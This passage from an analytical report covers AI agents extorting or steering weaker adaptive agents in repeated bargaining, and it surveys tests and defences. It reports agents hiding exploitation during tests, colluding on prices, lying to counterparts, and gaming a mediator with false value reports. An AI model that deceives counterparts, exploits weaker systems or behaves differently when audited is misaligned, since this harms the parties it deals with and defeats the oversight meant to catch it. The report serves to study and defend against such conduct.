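In games where each side responds to how the other behaved, regret can't be used to tell a good partner from a bad one, because it is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed and so leaves out the retaliation that would follow a defection. The exploited Gemma learner had a regret of about 1 per round, but a learner in stable mutual cooperation in the same game, earning 3 per round, would also have a regret of 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a full cooperator's regret is lower with the extorting agent (1.64 per round) than with tit-for-tat (2.00), even though tit-for-tat is the better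 partner.

A regret audit is more useful for auctions and tool choice, where the other side mostly doesn't punish or reward single moves. Even there, the learner has to know or estimate how well its other options would have done. In their main tests, Park and colleagues gave the learner this information after each round, but a real buyer sees only the result of the deal it made.

### Replacing one side's model

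The tester can also repeat the dealings with a different model on one side, as Anthropic did when it ran Project Deal with Opus and Haiku agents selling the same items. This doesn't require access to anyone's weights. But swapping models can't by itself distinguish better bargaining from steering, so the tester should also use a frozen copy.

The table of three partners gives an example, with tit-for-tat as the replacement for the extorting agent. The extorting agent earns 0.73 more per round than tit-for-tat against the weaker system after that system has adapted, but only 0.31 more against the frozen copy. The tester should treat the 0.31 as ordinary bargaining skill, because it doesn't depend on the weaker system's ability to adapt. The other 0.42 exists only because the system adapts.

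When swapping models, the tester also has to keep the rest of the setup the same. Liang and Xu found that prompts and roles affect the result too, so the tester should keep the prompts fixed and run each pair of models in both roles.

If swapping one model for another leaves the payoffs unchanged, the two models may still behave differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and groups of language models trade coloured chips under identical conditions. In the medium version of the game, the models captured 62% of the possible gains and the people 59%. But the people proposed fair-looking trades that others often rejected, while the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so newer models may bargain differently.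 Still, a tester who compared only the total gains would have missed the difference in style, and a more aggressive partner could exploit a generous style.

### Private information and behaviour under test

An honest buyer might also refuse to buy until the price fell, as the manufacturer's agent did. When the seller doesn't know what an item is worth to the buyer, refusing early offers is a normal way to show that it is worth little, and such delays occur even between rational players in economic models of bargaining. Refusals followed by a lower price are therefore weak evidence of steering. The tester can rule out this explanation by setting the item's value and telling both sides what it is. If the agent still refuses good offers from the live system but accepts them from a frozen copy, it is probably trying to move the price.

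An agent may also behave differently during a test. Hartline and colleagues warn that simulated inputs cover only a small part of what a pricing algorithm meets in use, and that a seller could hide bad behaviour during such tests. They point to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Reading a neural network's source code doesn't help much either, because it is hard to predict from the code how the network will act. Hartline and colleagues therefore prefer logs from actual use.

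An agent that exploits weaker systems can pass a test without recognising it as one. The highest-scoring strategies in the tournament by Knight and colleagues, many of which were trained to maximise score, extorted a number of weaker strategies but not each other. They would have looked cooperative if tested only against strong partners. Meulemans and colleagues likewise found that learning-aware agents extorted naive learners but not each other. Testers can therefore learn almost nothing about how an agent treats a weaker system by having it play copies of itself.

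### Who could run the tests

The three parties best placed to look for exploitation have access to different information.

| Test | Developer of the strong agent | Marketplace | Owner of the weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Yes, with a substitute for the weaker system | Only if the owner provides a copy | Yes |
| Slope | Yes, in simulated games | Only if it knows what deals are worth to both sides | Rarely, since the agent's gain is private |
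| Fading generosity | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a record kept across dealings |
| Regret | Yes, in simulated games | Yes, allowing for unknown costs | Yes, if the system records its probabilities |
| Model swap | Yes | Only if it runs the agents itself | On its own side only |

The simplest test is for the supplier, which owns the bot, to quote a fixed price on some randomly chosen days, let the bot set the price on the rest, and compare the profits. This would go wrong with a single large customer, because its agent could still lower the bot's price by refusing offers on the bot's days, then buy on those days once the price had fallen. Alternating whole months of fixed and bot-set prices would be safer. The supplier would learn whether adaptation was losing it money, but not who was responsible or whether they intended it.

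A small supplier may never collect enough deals to be sure that it is being exploited. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own few contracts, while the buyer's side sees all of them. A marketplace also sees many parties' deals, so it can check whether the same agent gets unusually good terms from one kind of weak system across many owners.

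Marketplaces may also have a reason to audit pricing algorithms for collusion. Hartline and colleagues observe that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay, which may recommend pricing algorithms to sellers, risk being held responsible if those algorithms fix prices. If sellers enter their costs into a platform's pricing tool, the platform can log them, which removes one unknown from a regret audit. But a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale has less reason to care how a buyer and a seller split the gains.

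The weaker system's developer can measure the risk before release by training a new agent against it, as Weis and colleagues did with their adapter. This test gives a rough estimate of how much a determined opponent could gain at the system's expense, but it can't detect whether anyone is already exploiting the system.

The strong agent's developer has the most control over the experiment, but published evaluations have mostly studied other risks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents searching for software flaws and building a game together. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight sellers began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny without one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with conversation, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected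 at the same time. Where Anthropic names the models, every agent in a run used the same one. No experiment pairs a strong model with a weaker one that adapts to it. Project Deal mixed strong and weak models, but only in one-off trades.

One of the August experiments comes close. A listening agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody tells the listener that any scout might lie. The reports overlap, so a listener that adapts can work out whom to distrust. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

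The lying scout gains nothing from the listener's mistakes and never changes its behaviour, so the experiment measures gullibility rather than exploitation. Anthropic could turn it into a test of exploitation by replacing the script with a strong model that earns more when the listener chooses badly, and by using a weaker model as the listener. If the strong model told the truth until the listener trusted it and then began to lie, that would be generosity that fades. A second run, with a listener whose trust in each scout stayed fixed, would show whether the strong model was responding to the listener's learning. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published such a test.

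## How could such exploitation be prevented?

The supplier's simplest defence is to turn off its bot's adaptation. A fixed price of $3 above cost would have earned it $90 in thirty days, compared with the $9 it earned from the agent that held out for low prices. But if the component's value to the manufacturer fell to $2.50 above cost, the supplier would sell nothing at the fixed price, while the adaptive bot would cut its price after one refusal and make ten sales over the month, earning $25.

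The bot sees only a refusal, so it can't tell a customer that won't pay $3 because the component isn't worth it from one that is waiting for a better price. Any discount meant for the first is also available to the second. A defence therefore has to give up some useful adaptation.

### Limiting how the weaker system adapts

A supplier can let its bot keep adapting in some ways and restrict the rest. The next table compares several limits on the bot, with the component again worth $10 above cost. In each row, the manufacturer's agent either buys whenever the price is no more than the component is worth or holds out for the lowest price the bot allows, whichever gains it more over thirty days. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any paper.

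| Supplier's bot | What the agent does | Supplier earns | Manufacturer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot, floor of $1 | Holds out | $9 | $81 |
| Floor raised to $3 | Holds out | $30 | $70 |
| Floor of $1, ceiling of $4 | Buys every day | $119 | $181 |
| Floor of $1, price steps a tenth as large | Buys every day | $133.50 | $166.50 |
| Price fixed at $3 | Buys every day | $90 | $210 |

A higher price floor (reserve price) raises what the supplier earns per sale but hardly changes the number of sales. The price still rises by $1 after each purchase, so the agent still buys only every third day.

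The price ceiling works better because it removes the agent's reason to refuse, which is that the price would otherwise climb to $10. If the price can't pass $4, the manufacturer loses at least $6 for each day it goes without the component, and the next price falls by only 50 cents. The supplier gives up little, since a buyer that never held out would have paid the original bot $122. In a long relationship, holding out is profitable again only if the ceiling is above $7. This threshold depends on what the component is worth to the manufacturer, which the supplier doesn't know. If the supplier guesses too low, it loses profit on buyers that would have paid more.

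Smaller price steps protect the supplier only for a while. With steps of 10 cents up and 5 cents down, refusing on the first day costs the manufacturer $7 and saves it at most $4.35 over the rest of the month. Over a year, the agent could refuse for forty days, then buy every third day at $1 and gain about $980, compared with about $250 from buying whenever the price was worth paying. Smaller steps also make the bot slower to react to real changes. If the component's value fell to $2.50, the bot would need ten refusals to lower its price to that level.

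A supplier with many customers can set one price for all of them and adjust it based on their combined demand. If the manufacturer places one order in a hundred, its refusals to buy barely lower the price, so it goes without the component and gains almost nothing. This doesn't protect a supplier that depends on one large buyer.

When the weaker system is a language model, its owner should enforce limits with ordinary code that checks each offer, not just with instructions in the prompt. The weakest models that Liang and Xu tested often accepted loss-making contracts that their prompts told them to reject. Code can enforce a price range, but it can't easily enforce a rule such as "don't let repeated refusals wear you down".

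An owner can also stop retraining the model on live dealings, or check each retrained version before releasing it. The check should compare the new version with a few simple strategies as well as with the previous version. Segura and colleagues' Gemma learner would have failed even a crude comparison with always defecting. But a model with fixed weights can still adapt in context, and Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort agents that adapt this way.

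### Learning rules, reciprocity and the option to leave

A learning rule with low swap regret limits an optimiser, in the long run, to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy in advance. This rules out schemes that depend on timing, such as a free period followed by a high price. It doesn't protect a seller from a buyer that commits to accepting only tiny prices, because that buyer's Stackelberg value is already almost the whole surplus. A reserve price covers that case, so a seller has good reason to use both.

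The drawback appears in games where both players gain from cooperating. The next table gives the weaker system's long-run average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, when its partner never changes strategy. The extorting agent uses an extortion factor of 3.

| Weaker system | With the extorting agent | With tit-for-tat | With an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
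| Learns its best response to the whole game | 1.91 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Has low swap regret | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

By definition, learning the best response does at least as well as the other two policies in every column. But not all partners are fixed in advance. A developer who knows the system will accept 1.91 has a reason to build an extorting agent, whereas such an agent gains nothing against tit-for-tat.

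Reciprocity is therefore worthwhile only if it changes the other agent's behavior. Suppose an extorting agent that meets tit-for-tat becomes fair with probability *q* and otherwise keeps extorting. Ignoring the time this change takes, tit-for-tat has an average payoff of 1 + 2*q*, so it does better than giving in if *q* is above about 45%.

The evidence on *q* depends on whether the partner is still learning. A new self-interested model that Piche and colleagues trained against a fixed reciprocal one learned to cooperate with it. An agent already deployed with fixed weights and a fixed strategy will not change, so the reciprocal system would lose 0.91 per round with no benefit. The reciprocal system's refusals could still help if the strong agent's developer retrains it on the results, or if many weak systems refuse at once, but one small supplier that retaliates alone mostly hurts itself.

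The weaker system can avoid that problem by leaving, if it has another partner to go to. If it could earn 2.5 per round elsewhere, an agent that had been extorting with factor 3 would have to lower the factor to about 1.56 to keep it. The agent's payoff per round would fall from 3.73 to 3.33, and the weaker system's would rise from 1.91 to 2.50. This protection depends on how good the alternative is, and there is no alternative if every other buyer runs the same agent.

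The system also has to leave soon enough to limit its losses. The tool-choosing agent that compared averages over all past calls stayed with its new vendor for 200 calls after the price rise. If it compared only the last 20 calls, it would leave after 14 and lose $2.80 instead of $40. The drawback of a short memory is that tools vary from call to call, so the agent will sometimes drop a good one after a run of bad luck. Checking prices directly could reduce this problem, because the agent can detect a price rise without averaging.

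Little published work seems to test any of these defences in a language model against an agent trained to exploit it. The support for price limits, exits and low swap regret comes mostly from theory and small calculations, and the experimental support for reciprocity comes from a few games.

### Changing what the stronger agent is rewarded for

Whoever trains the stronger agent can reward it for cooperating before any weaker system loses money. In a cooperative experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura and colleagues kept the learner's payoffs the same but paid the stronger agent, the shaper, 6 instead of 3 whenever both sides cooperated. When two naive learners played each other, both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each. When a learner played the shaper, the learner earned 2.86 and the shaper earned 5.88.

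The shaper's score includes the bonus, so it overstates what an owner would receive. Judging from the two scores, both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds. At the ordinary payoffs, the shaper would have earned about 3.04, compared with 3.96 for the shaper that exploited its partner. The change raises the two sides' total from 4.06 to about 5.9, but the shaper's owner loses roughly 0.9 per round.

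How the shaper's reward counts the learner's payoff matters, because a poor choice could leave the shaper, the stronger agent, as the one that loses. Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, and found that this moves the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Whatever the learner does, the sum is 2 higher if the shaper cooperates. Once the shaper always cooperates, the learner earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

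Advantage Alignment, the method Piche and colleagues used, avoids this by making concern for the other side conditional. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of players. With two, an action's adjusted advantage is

own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages) × (the other player's advantage)

where β sets how much the other side counts and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ is 1 and a defection gains the agent 1 and loses its partner 2. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the defection is worth 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, and training discourages it. If they add up to −1, it is worth 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 3, and training reinforces it. Even so, Piche and colleagues' results with generous models suggest that this kind of training doesn't fully protect a partner that never pushes back.

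Haggling over one item needs a different change to the reward. A buyer that values the seller's gain at half of its own still prefers to keep every dollar. The extra term only gives it more reason to avoid losing the deal, so it would take just as much as before from a seller that accepts anything. A reward that multiplies the two sides' shares would change the price it aims for. If the buyer's share of the surplus is *s*, the score 4*s*(1 − *s*) is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side takes everything. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained, which took 84% of the surplus in its deals, would score 0.54. But the developer would have to know the seller's cost to calculate this score, and usually doesn't outside a simulation.

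Training against varied partners made strong agents cooperate with each other but did not make them fair to naive learners. To protect weak systems, the training pool would have to include weak partners that retaliate or leave, so that exploiting them lowers a strong agent's reward.

### Developers' rules, and whether customers would accept them

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people and agents they don't work for. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests, and to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return.

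An honesty rule would forbid some of what trained models have done, such as telling a seller that the buyer can't pay more when it can, or claiming that scissors beat rock. It doesn't clearly forbid extortion, or the manufacturer's agent refusing to buy for four days, because the agent makes no false statement when it refuses and honesty doesn't require it to explain why. To cover steering, a developer would need a rule about outcomes, such as one against using a counterpart's predictable reactions to leave it worse off than a fixed offer would. To follow that rule, the agent would need to know what the counterpart would have earned from the fixed offer, and often it can't.

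Customers may not object to preventing exploitation where exploitation wastes gains. In the pricing example, the manufacturer gains $81 by refusing to buy, but it would gain $210 at a fixed price of $3 because it would get the component every day. Even with the bot that has a $4 ceiling, it gains $181. The manufacturer exploits the original bot only because the bot would otherwise raise its price to $10. A developer could therefore offer an agent that proposes a stable price in exchange for steady orders, and a customer looking for the best deal should want it.

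When two sides are dividing a fixed amount, every dollar a fair buying agent leaves to the seller comes from the buyer. Most buyers would prefer an agent that takes 84% of the surplus to one that takes half, so if only one developer limited its agents, it would lose customers to the others. A developer whose agents work for both buyers and sellers has more reason to accept limits, since one customer's gain is another's loss. But it may also charge more for a stronger model because that model gets better terms. Limits on this kind of bargaining would probably need to apply to all developers at once.

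### What a marketplace can change

A marketplace could try to help the weaker side by giving both agents more information. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, copies of the same model traded with one another. Each agent knew its own values or costs. Depending on the condition, it was also told nothing about the other side, given a coarse hint such as which goods the other side preferred, or told the other side's exact values.

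Full disclosure had its worst results in the auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. The Grok 4.7 agents' share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, while the Claude Sonnet 5 agents' share fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%.

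The cause was the agents' prices. When they had full information, sellers using every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers using every model but one bid further below their values. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer who values the item at 90 know each other's figures. If the seller asks 75 and the buyer bids 45, each is trying to take three quarters of the gain, and they don't trade.

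Disclosure also helped the better-placed agent gain at the other's expense. In one experiment two agents swapped goods, and in one third of the markets the second agent had more room than the first to raise its own gain in ways that reduced their total gain. When GPT-6 Sol agents learned each other's exact values for the goods in those markets, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation.

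Other results favour disclosure. Full information raised the total gains in swaps from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, and both of its agents gained. With ten kinds of goods, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models, presumably because good trades are hard to find among so many goods. A marketplace would have to test its own models and goods before choosing a policy.

When Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models with one another, full disclosure of what goods were worth lowered auction gains for all six pairs, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. Their comparison doesn't cover disclosure of which model is behind each agent. It also leaves out the case that matters most here, in which a strong agent meets a weak one repeatedly and learns from each deal.

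Another proposal is to disclose which model each agent uses, and the effect depends heavily on who is told. An owner who knows the other side uses a much stronger agent can upgrade, set tighter limits or refuse to deal. But a strong agent that learns it faces a weak system can skip the testing it would otherwise need to find partners worth extorting. A marketplace could therefore tell the owners and keep the information out of the agents' prompts, though an agent may still recognise its counterpart from how it behaves.

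**Mediators.** Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, a third copy of the same model instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. The mediator proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted. When the mediator had the agents' exact values, total gains came close to the maximum in the 30 markets tested. When it had only their rankings or no information, direct negotiation did better, because the agents could learn about each other in conversation.

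This arrangement gives an extorting agent far fewer ways to influence the weaker agent, which responds to a proposal instead of to a partner. But the mediator aims for the largest total value, and a proposal that gives one side nearly everything can have the same total as an equal one. The experiment also gave the mediator the agents' true values. In a real market the agents would have to report them, and a strong agent could learn which false reports earn it the best proposals. It would then be exploiting the mediator, and it could practice many times if the mediator had fixed weights and served a whole market.

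**Communication.** Agents that can talk could agree on terms or complain about bad treatment. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. The messages did not affect an agent's score or commit it to a move.

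With messages, agents switched moves between rounds 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8% without them. Mutual cooperation became 26 to 30 percentage points more common, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose by 0.40 to 1.04 per round. Much of the effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which behaved oddly without messages. In 91.5% of Qwen's games without messages, an agent changed its move every round. The switching rate fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, compared with 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

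Message content explains only part of this. In a test on Qwen that changed only the latest message, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. Messages also had different effects depending on what the partner had just done, which suggests that the models don't automatically believe what their partner says.

The agents that Lorè and colleagues studied had not learned to exploit each other, so the result is little evidence about defence. Steadier play makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also makes a system easier to predict. A shaper could send friendly messages while it withdraws its cooperation, without reducing its own payoff.

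A marketplace could give everyone the same model, which would remove the differences between Opus and Haiku users that Anthropic found in Project Deal, but some deals would still be uneven. When two copies of Grok 4.7 bargained over one good and both knew exactly what it was worth to each side, the seller received 98.7% of the gain if it made the first offer and 17.4% if the buyer did. The rules would therefore have to rotate who starts or allow longer negotiations. Longer negotiations evened out the split for several other models. Under full information, GPT-6 Sol's score for balanced agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. However, a marketplace can only equalise agents that it runs itself, and companies with strong agents have good reason to bring their own.

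Audits using frozen copies and scripted weak partners could catch what these rules miss, but it is hard to decide what counts as a violation. A limit on how unevenly two agents may divide their gains would penalise a seller that merely happened to go first. Auditors could instead flag agents that take most of the extra gain created by a counterpart's adaptation, and ask an agent's owner for an explanation before removing it.

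### What regulators have said, and whom the law protects

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect the customers' decisions.

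The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, comes closer to discussing exploitation. One concern is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer its user towards products that suit someone else. The CMA thinks an AI agent is likely to break the law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. It gives the example of an agent that negotiates offers and switches providers for a consumer, and suggests confirmation before high-risk actions, audit logs and clear liability if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The CMA does not favour sweeping new regulation, which it thinks could hold back innovation.

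The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of four UK regulators, including the CMA. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that doesn't set policy, the regulators agree that AI agents fall under existing law. They also warn that a network of agents can cause harm even when each agent looks harmless, which makes the harm hard to detect and responsibility hard to assign. At a DRCF event in Parliament, described in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, the CMA's Karen Croxson said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

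In June, US Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was clear enough about what happens when a payment between agents goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

The UK documents protect people, and they protect software only insofar as it acts for a person. They clearly cover a retailer whose agent misleads a shopper. If the retailer's agent never contacts the shopper and only exploits the way the shopper's agent adapts, the shopper still pays more, and a court might treat that as harm to the shopper. The CMA's guidance doesn't discuss this case.

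The supplier in the pricing example has less protection because it is a business, not a consumer buying from the manufacturer. When the CMA and the DRCF discuss agents and competition law, they mainly address collusion and lock-in. Liability would also be hard to establish if the manufacturer's agent only declined to buy. The supplier could instead write a price range and a minimum order into its contract with the manufacturer. It would then only have to prove that the manufacturer broke the contract, not that an agent had steered its bot.
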